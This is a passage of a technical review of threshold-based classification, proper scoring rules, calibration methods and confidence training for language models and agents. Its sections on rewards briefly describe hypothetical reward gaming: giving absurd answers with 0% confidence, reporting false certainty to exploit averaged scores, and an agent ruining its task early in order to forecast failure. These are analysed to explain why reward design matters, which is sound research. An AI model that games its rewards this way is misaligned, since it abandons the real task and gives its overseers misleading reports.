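Another reply is to train models to follow thresholds. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75. Qwen2.5-7B did better in a single run, beating constant abstention at the unseen threshold of 0.75. These results show that threshold-following is fragile, but they come from small models and one training recipe, so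 they don't show that it can't be learned.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, can teach the model a single confidence threshold for answering that is never stated explicitly. The method TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 2p−1, which is positive only when p is above 1/2. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this threshold is the same however hard the questions are. *TIAR* varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on the question, from +1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds.

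*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and other terms in the reward are ignored, stopping has the higher expected reward once the chance of finishing correctly falls below r. Developers can raise r to make the model stop more often. In all these schemes the developer chooses the threshold during training, so a user who weighs errors differently can't change it by moving a cut-off, as they could with a logistic score.

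### Rewarding a stated confidence

A user who needs several thresholds can instead ask for the probability itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, answer and then state a confidence q. The reward is correctness minus the Brier loss. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it equals

y − (y−q)².

As in Karni's method, this is equivalent to drawing a threshold t at random. If abstaining earns t and the model's answer counts only when q is above t, the average score is qy + (1−q²)/2. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the reward above, so the Brier reward is a rescaled average of the model's score over all thresholds.

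If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². Since p² increases with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. This incentive requires both halves of the reward. With the Brier term alone, the highest expected reward for a given answer is −p(1−p), so a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0%.

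The size of the second term matters for the same reason. Doubling the Brier term gives an honest model with a 30% chance of being right an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is worse than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier loss with the log loss causes the same problem, since the honest model's expected reward is then about −0.31. A strictly proper score elicits honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but does not by itself elicit a good answer.

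Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration. Ordinary rewards for correctness, by contrast, often damaged calibration and led to more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. When a model answers the same question several times, giving more weight to answers with higher stated confidence can also help.

The expected reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly, but training still has to teach it to do so, and the confidence it learns may be of little use. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state confidence by imitating estimates of p, without a proper-score reward. In two of three runs, the model gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of its answers. This was closer to its actual accuracy than its original, nearly constant high confidence, but useless for deciding which questions to answer. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which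 learned to use 14 different confidence values. Even when the confidences are good, someone still has to choose a threshold and apply it.

### Scoring an agent's confidence during a task

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a user may want to intervene before it fails. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore ask at every step for the probability that the task will eventually succeed. They score each forecast against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule, then add up the scores with a fixed positive weight for each step. Their usual weights fall steadily because there is still time to act on early forecasts. A task with four steps, for example, has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

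If the rule is strictly proper, the agent gets the best expected total only by reporting the true probability at each step. The steps need not be independent, because the argument applies to each one separately, given everything the agent has seen so far.

Averaging an agent's forecasts before scoring them can reward dishonest reports. Suppose the agent honestly reports a 50% chance of success at the first step and 80% at the second. The average is 65%, although the chance of success is now 80%. By reporting 100% at the second step, the agent raises the average to 75% and lowers its expected Brier loss.

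Raghu and colleagues tested their scores on Gemma 4 31B in four settings: customer support (Tau2-Bench), online shopping (WebShop) and two sets of questions that require searching Wikipedia (StrategyQA and HotpotQA). In 201 customer-support runs, the model's confidences clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. Recalibrating them changed the AUC, which measures only ranking, by 0.01, but improved the log score by 5.67. The raw confidences had scored 5.66 worse than a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. After recalibration they scored 0.008 better than that forecast, so they gave very little information about which runs would succeed.

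The size of that improvement depends on the cap placed on forecasts. Log loss is infinite for a forecast of 100% on a task that fails, so Raghu and colleagues cap forecasts at 99.9999%, which gives such an error a loss of 13.8. A cap of 99% would reduce that loss to 4.6 and make the improvement considerably smaller.

They use the log score by default and compare it with the Brier score and a score from the Beta family of threshold weights, Beta(2,4). They suggest that a Beta score with α below β can emphasise overconfidence on tasks that fail. Under their formulas, however, Beta(2,4) has a maximum penalty of 1/60 on a failed task (for a forecast of 100%) and 1/30 on a successful one (for a forecast of 0%). This is because its weight is concentrated at low thresholds (the mean is 1/3), where a missed success is penalised more than a false alarm. Beta(4,2) reverses the two maximum penalties,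 so it would better suit someone concerned mainly with confident forecasts on tasks that fail.

Many agents run out of steps before the outcome is known. In WebShop, Raghu and colleagues analysed 163 completed runs and 145 that had reached the 30-step limit, after excluding another 192 for malformed output. The average log score was −0.816 for the completed runs and −0.657 when unfinished runs were included as failures. The score rose because the agent's recalibrated forecasts of success averaged about 38%, which made the penalty for a failure relatively small, and not because its forecasting had improved.

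Counting unfinished runs as failures also makes the best forecast the probability of succeeding within the limit, instead of the probability of succeeding eventually. To estimate the difference, Raghu and colleagues continued 87 unfinished HotpotQA runs several times each. About 68% never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. Using these success rates lowered the average score from −0.469 to −0.574.

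Raghu and colleagues recommend the score for evaluating forecasts or training a separate confidence estimator, but not as the agent's only reward. The proof that the score is proper assumes that the agent's behaviour is fixed. An agent that can change its behaviour could improve its score by ruining the task at the first step and forecasting failure with certainty, just as a model rewarded only by the Brier term could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

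## Rebuilding a probability from many threshold decisions

A hard classifier for the threshold 0.2 predicts only whether a patient's risk is above 20%. Using a classifier for each of many thresholds narrows the risk to a short interval, and so recovers a probability from labels alone. Wang, Shen and Liu (2008), in *Probability estimation for large-margin classifiers*, did this with support vector machines, whose hinge loss gives no probability by itself.

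### A support vector machine for every threshold

Wang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Multiclass Probability Estimation With Support Vector Machines*, describe the two-class method before extending it to more classes. It works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of thresholds, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. For each threshold c, train an SVM after multiplying the hinge loss of every positive case by 1−c and that of every negative case by c.
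3. For a new case, list the predicted labels in order of threshold and find where they change from positive to negative.
4. Estimate the probability as the midpoint of the two thresholds on either side of the change.

The weights in step 2 move the SVM's threshold from 1/2 to c. For scores between −1 and 1, the slope of the expected loss is now c − η instead of 1 − 2η, so the best score is +1 if η is above c and −1 if it is below. (Wang, Zhang and Wu state in a lemma that the best score is η − c, but their proof gives only its sign. If the lemma were right, a single fit would reveal the probability.)

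Suppose a patient's true risk is 34% and all nine classifiers are correct. The labels are positive at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and negative from 0.4 upwards, so the estimate is 35%. If all nine labels are negative, the risk is between 0% and 10% and the estimate is 5%. When all the labels are correct, the estimate is within five percentage points of the true risk. The patient at 30%, whose risk equals one of the thresholds, could get an estimate of either 25% or 35%.

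An error of five points is small for a patient at 34% but large for one at 1%, who gets the same estimate as a patient at 9%. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so Elkan's bank could place most of them in the range where it decides whether to refuse payments.

Zeng and Zhang (2022) point out in *Linear Algorithms for Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation* that the number of thresholds limits the precision of the estimates. The estimates converge to the true probabilities if the gaps between thresholds shrink to zero as the sample grows, the class of functions is rich enough, and the complexity penalty fades at a suitable rate.

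The main drawback is the number of fits. Guaranteeing an error of at most half a percentage point takes 99 evenly spaced thresholds, even if every label is correct. Choosing the size of the penalty requires more fits. Wang, Zhang and Wu estimate the probabilities with each candidate penalty and compare their log loss on separate data, so ten candidates and nine thresholds require 90 fits. With more than two classes, they repeat the procedure for every pair of classes, so four types of tumour require six pairs and 540 fits. Zeng and Zhang reduce the six pairs to three by comparing one baseline class with each of the others.

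Wang, Shen and Liu reduce the computation for SVMs by deriving a solution path, which tracks how the solution changes instead of solving each problem from scratch. They report that the method is highly competitive with the alternatives, especially when there are far more features than cases.

A very fine grid may also be wasteful. If the estimates vary by five points from one training sample to another, spacing the thresholds one point apart adds little. A user who needs the probabilities only for certain decisions can include the thresholds for those decisions in the grid.

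### When the decisions contradict each other

If a patient's risk is above 40%, it is also above 30%. Separately trained classifiers can contradict this. With two features and linear scores, each classifier's boundary is a straight line, and two lines that are not parallel cross. On one side of the crossing point, patients between the lines get a negative label at 0.3 and a positive one at 0.4. Only the ideal decisions are guaranteed to avoid such contradictions, although Zeng and Zhang write as if fitted scores always fall as the threshold rises, which would rule them out for trained classifiers too. Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007) apply the same idea to boosted trees in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*. They expect contradictions mainly at thresholds close to the true probability, where the labels are hardest to get right.

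When the labels change more than once, choosing an estimate requires a rule. Wang, Zhang and Wu take the midpoint between the lowest threshold with a negative label and the highest with a positive one. Mease and colleagues start at the threshold 1/2 and move outwards until the label changes. A third rule counts the positive labels and ignores their order. The table compares the three rules on a grid of tenths.

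| Labels from 0.1 to 0.9 | Midpoint of extremes | Outwards from 1/2 | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + − − − − − − | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| + + − + − − − − − | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| + + + − − − − + − | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

In the last row, a stray label at 0.8 moves the midpoint estimate by 25 points and the count by 10, but doesn't change the estimate from Mease and colleagues' rule. Their rule also has the advantage of always agreeing with the original classifier about which class is more likely.

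Counting is equivalent to sorting the labels so that the positive ones come first, which lowers the total threshold loss whatever the outcome. In the second row, sorting reduces the total loss from missed positives from 2.2 to 2.1 if the patient is sick, and the total loss from false alarms from 0.7 to 0.6 if the patient is healthy. Contradictory decisions are therefore worse than their sorted version for users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the grid.

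One can also prevent contradictions during training by fitting all the boundaries together, with the constraint that they don't cross. The fits then depend on each other, so one can no longer run them separately with standard software.

### What good decisions guarantee

Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*, turn the idea into a general procedure called probing, which estimates probabilities using a method for training binary classifiers. Probing guarantees that accurate binary decisions lead to accurate probabilities.

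The threshold loss shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose the thresholds are very dense, and the estimate is the share of them with a positive label. If this estimate exceeds η by h, then thresholds above η that cover a total length of at least h must have the wrong label. A wrong label at a distance u from η has a regret of u, so the average regret over all thresholds is smallest when the errors are at the thresholds nearest to η. It is then h²/2, as it was for a false report in Karni's method. The same holds if the estimate is too low. The squared error of the estimate is therefore at most twice the average regret of the decisions. If the average regret is 0.0002, the root-mean-square error of the probabilities is at most two percentage points.

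The bound depends on the average regret over thresholds, so a few bad classifiers have little effect. With 99 thresholds, one wrong label changes the estimated probability by only about one percentage point. But the bound is proportional to the square root of the average regret, so halving the bound requires cutting the average regret to a quarter.

### Moving the threshold by resampling

If a training method doesn't accept weights, or works poorly with them, one can change the mix of positive and negative cases in the training data instead. If every positive case appears four times and every negative case once, the odds of a positive outcome are four times as high for every x. A patient at 20%, with odds of 1 to 4, now has odds of 1 to 1. An ordinary classifier trained on the new data with a threshold of 1/2 therefore separates patients above 20% from those below. For a threshold c, one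 multiplies the ratio of positive to negative cases by (1−c)/c.

Mease and colleagues apply this approach to AdaBoost with classification trees. AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss, whose link should turn scores into probabilities, but they show that the link often fails in practice. The trees can eventually separate the training cases perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling as the scores grow without limit. In one simulation, test cases with true probabilities between 70% and 80% should have had scores between 0.42 and 0.69. After 800 rounds of boosting, their median score was above 6, which the link converts to a probability of more than 99.999%. The labels remained good because they depend only on the sign of the score.

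Resampling causes problems in boosting. Leaving out cases from one class wastes data, and duplicating cases becomes less effective over many rounds. AdaBoost repeatedly reweights the training cases, and identical copies always change weight together, so duplicating a case only gives it a larger starting weight. The effect of the starting weights fades with more rounds, and the threshold drifts back towards 1/2. In an example from Mease and colleagues with two features and a threshold of 0.9, the boundary was about right after 50 rounds but had started to drift by 1,000. When they added a little random noise to the features of each copy, which they call jittering, the boundary was still about right after 5,000 rounds.

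They then trained AdaBoost at nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. To reduce contradictions, they built the nine training sets from overlapping samples and reused the same noise. The table gives the average squared error of the probabilities after 800 rounds for the version that leaves out cases. LogitBoost is a form of boosting that minimises the log loss directly, and a random forest averages many trees.

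| Data | Nine thresholds | AdaBoost with link | LogitBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 500 cases, noisy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 features, 5,000 cases, little noise | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 features, 5,000 cases | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| German credit records | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The first three rows are simulations, where the error is the distance from the true probability. In the last row the true probability is unknown, so the error is measured against the outcome instead.

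The nine classifiers gave much better probabilities than the link in three of the four cases. The exception had plenty of data and true probabilities close to 0 or 1, so extreme forecasts did little harm. But the comparison was with boosting run for 800 rounds without any safeguard against overfitting. In the example with two features, both kinds of boosting gave reasonably accurate probabilities after only five rounds. A random forest, which needs only one fit, also often did about as well as the nine classifiers, and Mease and colleagues say they don't mean to show that their method is superior. Their results better support the claims that good labels can coexist with very poor scores and that one can recover usable probabilities from the labels.

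### Separate fits or one score

The usual alternative is to fit one score and cut it at several points. The resulting decisions can't contradict each other, because everyone above the higher cut is also above the lower one. If the score is linear, all the boundaries are parallel. Separate fits can use different features, or weigh them differently, at each threshold.

Buja and colleagues express this advantage as an inequality. For any weighting of the threshold losses, the lowest total that a single model can achieve is at least as high as the total from choosing the best model in the same class separately for each threshold. The best single model is always one of the options at each threshold, so choosing separately cannot do worse.

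For example, suppose two tests, A and B, divide patients into three equally large groups. Patients negative on both tests have a risk of 10%, those positive only on A have 30%, and those positive on both have 70%. The model can use only one test.

- For a threshold of 0.2, test A gives the right decision for everyone.
- For a threshold of 0.5, test B gives the right decision for everyone.
- A single forecast based on A must give the groups at 30% and 70% the same number, so one of them gets the wrong decision at 0.5.
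- A single forecast based on B must give the groups at 10% and 30% the same number, so one of them gets the wrong decision at 0.2.

Separate fits have no regret here, while the best single forecast has an average regret of 0.1/3, or about 0.033, from its error at 0.2. If the model could use both tests, a single forecast would also have no regret, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal.

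The inequality applies to the lowest loss on the whole population, or on the training sample. When data are limited, separate fits may not do better on new cases, because they have more freedom to overfit and information about one threshold doesn't help with the next.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling requires only one SVM. One trains it as usual, computes its score f for a set of labelled cases, preferably ones it was not trained on, and fits a logistic regression with f as the only feature:

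q = 1/(1 + e^(−(a+bf))).

This second step only has to learn the two numbers a and b. For example, with a = −0.5 and b = 1.5, a score of −1 becomes 12% and a score of 1 becomes 73%. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* notes that the conversion doesn't change how the scores rank the cases.

This takes much less computation than training at many thresholds, and it works well when the score ranks cases by their true risk and the curve has roughly the right shape. But it can't separate patients who have the same score. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the SVM's score would be −1 for everyone whose risk is below 50%, and Platt scaling would give all of them the same probability. Platt scaling is useful in practice partly because fitted scores don't reach this limit and still vary with the risk.

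Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, describes what calibration can and can't repair. Let η_f be the actual frequency of positive outcomes among cases with score f. For a forecast q based only on the score, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E(η − q)² = E(η − η_f)² + E(η_f − q)².

Platt scaling, or any other method that uses only the score, can reduce the last term. The term E(η − η_f)², called the grouping loss, measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same score. Suppose patients with true risks of 5% and 30% are equally common and all have the score −1. The best calibrated forecast for both is 17.5%, which leaves a grouping loss of 0.125², or about 0.016. Although this forecast is calibrated, a doctor who used it with a treatment threshold of 20% would leave the patients at 30% untreated.

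The grouping loss is zero if the score always rises with the true probability, since the score then keeps all the information in the features about the outcome. Otherwise, reducing it requires using the features again. Tasche finds that probing can reduce both terms because it trains a new classifier on the features at each threshold instead of reusing one score.

### One threshold question per example

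All these methods involve training a model and then using it. An outsider may instead want to evaluate a finished model that gives answers but hides its probabilities. Plaud and colleagues assume that the outsider has labelled examples and can ask, once per example, whether the hidden probability q is at least some threshold t. Each reply gives little information about q, but many replies, spread over different examples and thresholds, are enough to estimate the model's average score.

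A proper score can be estimated without learning the forecast q. One draws a threshold T at random between 0 and 1, asks whether q is at least T, and computes the threshold loss L_T(y, q) from the reply and the known outcome y. Multiplying this loss by the threshold weight ω(T) gives an unbiased estimate of the score, because averaging over all possible draws adds up the weighted threshold losses, which gives exactly the score of q.

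Take a hidden forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens. With the Brier score, a threshold below 0.7 gives an estimate of 0, and a threshold T above 0.7 gives 2(1−T), which is at most 0.6. The average is 0.09, the correct Brier loss, but no single estimate is reliable. Plaud and colleagues show that when the event happens, the random threshold adds a variance of

(4/3)(1−q)³ − (1−q)⁴.

This variance is about 0.028 for q = 0.7 and never exceeds 1/3. By symmetry, the same limit holds when the event does not happen. With 10,000 examples, the random thresholds therefore add a standard error of at most about 0.006 to the average score.

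For the log loss, the added variance when the event happens is 1/q − 1 − (log q)², which grows without limit as q approaches 0. It is 0.3 for q = 0.7, 78 for q = 0.01 and 951 for q = 0.001. Only thresholds above q produce a loss, and when q is tiny, those just above it have a very large weight but are rarely drawn. If the model is calibrated, confident mistakes are rare enough that the average added variance is at most 1. If the model is often confidently wrong, the estimate can be very noisy.

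Plaud and colleagues therefore recommend drawing thresholds from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which puts more of them near 0 and 1, and dividing each estimate by the density of the threshold drawn. This keeps the average correct and reduces the added variance at q = 0.001 from 951 to about 141.

### The slower rate for calibration error

Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, is harder to estimate. It requires grouping the examples by forecast, but a single reply doesn't show which group an example belongs to. The number of forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7 is the number above 0.6 minus the number above 0.7, and Plaud and colleagues have to estimate these two from different examples. Each threshold gets only a fraction of the data, and the errors add up over the groups.

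They prove that the mean squared error of their estimate from N examples shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/5), up to a constant. With access to the probabilities, the bound is N^(−2/3). Cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes about 316 times as much data without the probabilities, compared with about 32 times with them. Their simulations closely followed both rates, but a better one-question method may exist.

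### Results with language models

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. If it can reply only "A" for true or "B" for false, its probability of "A" depends only on the difference between the two logits. Some providers let users add a constant to a chosen word's logit. If the model always gives the reply with the higher logit, adding −log(t/(1−t)) to the logit of "A" makes it reply "A" exactly when its original probability of "A" was at least t. For t = 0.8, the constant is about −1.39.

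Plaud and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ and multiple-choice questions from MMLU converted to true-or-false. Because the models were open, the researchers could compare their results with the models' actual probabilities. With one query per example, they estimated calibration error much more accurately than by asking the models to state their confidence. An existing method that recovers each hidden probability through repeated queries needed four or five per example to do as well.

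They also used the replies to recalibrate the models by temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one number, α. This is Platt scaling with the model's log-odds as the score and no constant term. With α = 1/2, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%.

Ideally, α would minimise the estimated log loss, but the simplest estimate contains α as a factor. On any finite sample, this estimate falls to zero as α does, while the true loss approaches log 2, about 0.69, because every forecast approaches 1/2. Plaud and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the difference between the loss and that of a constant forecast of 1/2.

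With one query for each of 1,024 calibration questions, this method achieved on average over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling achieves with full access to the probabilities. The paper doesn't prove that the fitted α converges to the best value, so the support for this part is experimental. The method also requires a provider that lets users adjust logits, which not all do. Users who can also set the temperature can apply the correction directly to the hidden model by setting its temperature to 1/α.

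## When aiming at a few thresholds beats estimating the whole probability

An accurate estimate of η(x) gives the right decision at every threshold, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model there would be little reason to aim at only a few. In practice, data are limited and models often have the wrong functional form, so the choice of target affects which errors remain. In kernel methods, it also affects how long each prediction takes.

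### The price in support vectors

A kernel classifier scores a case by multiplying its similarity to each training case by a coefficient and adding up the results. Support vectors are the training cases whose coefficient is not zero. The classifier can drop all the others without changing any score, so it predicts faster when there are fewer support vectors.

With the usual squared penalty, the size of a case's coefficient is proportional to the slope of the loss at that case's margin. The coefficient can therefore be zero only if the margin lies where the loss is flat, or at the knot where the flat part begins. The logistic and exponential losses are never flat, so every training case is a support vector. The hinge loss is flat for margins above 1.

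Suppose many patients have η = 0.3 and the SVM's scores for them are all close to −1, the best score. The sick patients have margins close to −1, where the hinge loss has slope −1, so all of them are support vectors. The healthy patients have margins close to 1, some just below the knot, where the slope is −1, and some just above it, where the slope is 0. At the minimum, the slopes for sick and healthy patients must cancel, so the healthy patients just below the knot also make up 30% of the total, and 60% of these patients are support vectors. In general, the share is twice the smaller of η and 1−η, a result that Bartlett and Tewari credit to Ingo Steinwart.

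Bartlett and Tewari extend it to other losses that become flat at a knot. With their blend of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge, all patients with a 25% to 75% chance of being sick become support vectors, whether sick or healthy, because their margins are below 1, where the blend is not flat. For patients with a 10% chance, the best score is −1. At that score, the slope is −2 for a sick patient and −2/3 just below the knot for a healthy one, so three healthy support vectors balance each sick one. The share of these patients who become support vectors is therefore 10% + 30% = 40%.

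| Loss | Where it identifies η | Support vectors at η = 0.1 | At η = 0.4 | With η spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Nowhere | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Blend | 1/4 to 3/4 | 40% | 100% | 75% |
| Squared hinge | Everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Giving up probability estimates in the middle of the range doesn't restore sparsity. Bartlett and Tewari prove that if a margin loss identifies even a single value of η below 1/2, say 0.25, then every case between 25% and 75% becomes a support vector. The same happens with a piecewise linear loss for thresholds at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. It identifies no exact probability between them, but its best scores there are inner knots, where the loss has a negative slope on both sides. The number of support vectors depends on how far apart the outermost thresholds are, and adding thresholds between them doesn't increase it.

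Giving up on estimating extreme probabilities does help. Bartlett and Tewari suggest that it may not matter much whether a probability is 96% or 99%. If a loss from their family identifies η only between 5% and 95%, about 20% of the patients with η = 1% become support vectors instead of all of them.

These shares are limits as the sample grows and the penalty slowly shrinks. They don't matter for linear models and neural networks, which don't use the training cases when making predictions. For those models, aiming at a few thresholds is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions.

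### A family of losses from soft to hard

Liu, Zhang and Wu (2011), in *Hard or Soft Classification?*, introduced a family of losses called large-margin unified machines, or LUMs, in order to compare hard and soft methods on equal terms. One parameter moves the loss from soft to hard. They call it c, but k avoids confusion with a threshold. For a margin z, the loss is

- 1 − z if z is below k/(1+k),
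- [1/(1+k)] × [a/((1+k)z − k + a)]^a otherwise.

The second parameter, a, controls how quickly the loss falls for large margins. With k = 0, the loss starts to curve at a margin of zero. With k = 1 and a = 1, it is the loss used in an earlier method, distance-weighted discrimination. As k grows, the straight part extends towards a margin of 1 and the curved tail shrinks, so the loss approaches the hinge loss.

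The threshold weight makes it clear what k does. Take a = 1. For η above 1/2, the slope formula gives an ideal score of

[k − 1 + √(η/(1−η))]/(1+k),

and the ideal score for 1−η is the same with a minus sign. Substituting these scores into the loss turns it into a loss on probabilities, which equals

[1/(1+k)] × boosting loss + [2k/(1+k)] × 0-1 loss.

At k = 0 this is the boosting loss of AdaBoost with a different link. As k increases, weight moves from the whole range of thresholds to the single threshold 1/2.

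| k | Multiple of boosting loss | Multiple of 0-1 loss | Ideal score at η = 0.3 | Ideal score at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.53 | −3.36 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.76 | −2.18 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −0.95 | −1.24 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | −0.995 | −1.02 |

As with the smooth version of the hinge loss, every finite k gives the two patients different scores, but at k = 99 the gap is less than 0.03. *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (2012) describes a similar family with a temperature in place of k. This family connects the logistic loss with the hinge loss, which is the limit as the temperature goes to zero.

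Zhang and Liu (2013), in *Multicategory Large-Margin Unified Machines*, extended LUMs to more than two classes and compared hard and soft members of the family in experiments. Soft members tended to classify more accurately when the true probabilities changed smoothly with the features. Hard members could do better when the probabilities were difficult to estimate, for example when they followed a step function. On noisy data with outliers, soft members were unstable and intermediate members tended to work best. Liu and colleagues had not seen this last pattern with two classes. Zhang and Liu warn that their observations may not hold for every problem and recommend using the data to choose the parameter that controls softness.

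Moving a LUM between hard and soft classification only changes how much weight it puts on 1/2. This doesn't help a doctor whose threshold is 20%, or a clinic that needs three thresholds. Kimes and colleagues therefore vary the task instead, using the tangent surrogates to target whichever thresholds the task requires.

### Simulations with stepwise probabilities

In the simulations of Kimes and colleagues, the true probability depends on one feature and rises in steps. In the first set, this feature is spread evenly from −8 to 8 and the steps are equally wide:

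- With one threshold, at 1/2, the true probability is 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right.
- With two, at 1/3 and 2/3, it is 1/6, then 1/2, then 5/6.
- With three, at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, it is 1/8, then 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

The data had 2, 10 or 50 features, and a random rotation mixed the relevant one with the others. Kimes and colleagues trained each classifier, which used a linear score, on 100 cases and chose the size of its penalty on another 100. They then computed the target loss on 10,000 test cases and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

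The piecewise linear losses beat logistic regression in every setting. The gap was largest with one threshold and shrank as thresholds were added. A second set of simulations, with steps of unequal width, showed the same pattern. Kimes and colleagues present the results only as graphs, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

They attribute the shrinking gap to the piecewise linear loss approaching the logistic loss as thresholds are added. That is plausible, but the true probabilities also changed. A curve with four steps is closer to a smooth one than a curve with two, so the problem also became easier for logistic regression.

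More importantly, the thresholds matched the data. Each one falls exactly halfway between two steps, so no case has a true probability close to a threshold. The nearest cases are 25 percentage points away with one threshold, about 17 with two and 12.5 with three. This is the most favourable situation possible under the low-noise condition. Kimes and colleagues say they want to illustrate the advantage of a target that matches the form of the data. They did not test misplaced thresholds or a smoothly rising probability.

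Kimes and colleagues also tuned the methods differently. They chose the penalty for the piecewise linear classifiers using the target loss, which was also the measure of success, and the penalty for logistic regression using its likelihood. To see how much this could matter, suppose we had unlimited data and no penalty. With two thresholds and the cut-offs that Kimes and colleagues use, the best linear score under each loss would place its boundaries as follows.

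| True probability | True boundaries | Logistic loss | Piecewise linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps of equal width | ±2.67 | ±2.57 | ±2.12 |
| Narrow middle step | ±0.60 | ±1.11 | ±0.95 |

The logistic loss comes closer to the truth in the first row, so the opposite result in the simulation must be due to the small sample or the tuning. A larger penalty flattens the score and moves the boundaries outwards, from 2.12 towards 2.67. Tuning by the target loss would favour such a penalty. With one threshold, where the gap was largest, both losses would give the exact boundary with unlimited data, because the problem is symmetric about it.

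In the second row, the piecewise linear loss is better for a linear score, though it still puts about 9% of cases in the wrong interval, compared with 13% for the logistic loss.

Kimes and colleagues also analysed brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. They trained a classifier on 93 measurements from 225 healthy people and 186 with early Alzheimer's disease, using thresholds at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. They applied it to 393 people with mild cognitive impairment, 167 of whom developed Alzheimer's during the study. The four groups' scores overlapped considerably, but each group's scores peaked in a different interval, in the expected order from healthy to stable impairment, progressive impairment and Alzheimer's.

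This example illustrates the method but does not test it against another. Logistic regression might well have put the groups in the same order. A doctor also could not quote the intervals to a patient as risks. The training data contained only healthy people and people who already had the disease, in proportions set by the study's recruitment, so "50% to 75%" does not mean that this share of people with impairment will develop Alzheimer's.

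### Tailoring the loss to one threshold

Buja and colleagues keep a strictly proper scoring rule but concentrate its weight around the threshold of interest, which they call tailoring. They fit a linear model by repeated weighted least squares. With the logistic link, a training case whose current forecast is q gets the weight

ω(q)[q(1−q)]².

For the log loss, this is q(1−q), so a case at 90% counts about a third as much as a case at 50%. For the Beta weight with α = 9 and β = 1, whose average threshold is 0.9, a case at 90% counts 14 times as much as one at 50%. The fit then follows the data near 90% closely and depends little on data elsewhere.

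David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti proposed this kind of reweighting in 2003, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that the 2003 procedure amounts to minimising a proper scoring rule. They also recreate Hand and Vinciotti's artificial example, in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase over a square. The probability increases in proportion to the angle around the bottom left corner, from 0 along the bottom edge to 1 along the left edge. The boundary for any threshold is a straight line from that corner, at 27 degrees above the bottom edge for a threshold of 0.3 and at 45 degrees for 0.5.

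A linear score can match any one of these lines but not two at once, because its boundaries are all parallel. With 4,000 simulated cases, logistic regression gave compromise boundaries at about 45 degrees, so its boundary for 0.3 had the wrong direction. A Beta weight with an average threshold of 0.3 gave a boundary close to the true one. Tailoring works when the model is wrong overall but nearly right at the threshold, as in this artificial example.

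For real data, Buja and colleagues used a well-known set of diabetes records from Pima Indians, with 724 usable cases. They randomly assigned 80% of the cases to training and 20% to testing. They fitted ordinary logistic regression on 200 such splits and a model tailored to a threshold of 0.9 on another 200. (The paper gives three different pairs of values for α and β, but all have an average of 0.9.) They compared the threshold losses at 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The tailored model was clearly better at 0.95, and its advantage was borderline at 0.9. It was slightly worse at 0.5, as expected.

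This is modest support, because all 400 splits came from the same 724 people. The comparison shows that the difference is not an accident of how the data were divided, but it is weaker evidence about a new group of patients. A threshold of 0.95 also treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed case, which is an odd choice for diabetes, where doctors would more often want a low threshold. The experiment tested no threshold below 0.5, although in a plot with two features the boundary for 0.1 was the one clearly not parallel to the others.

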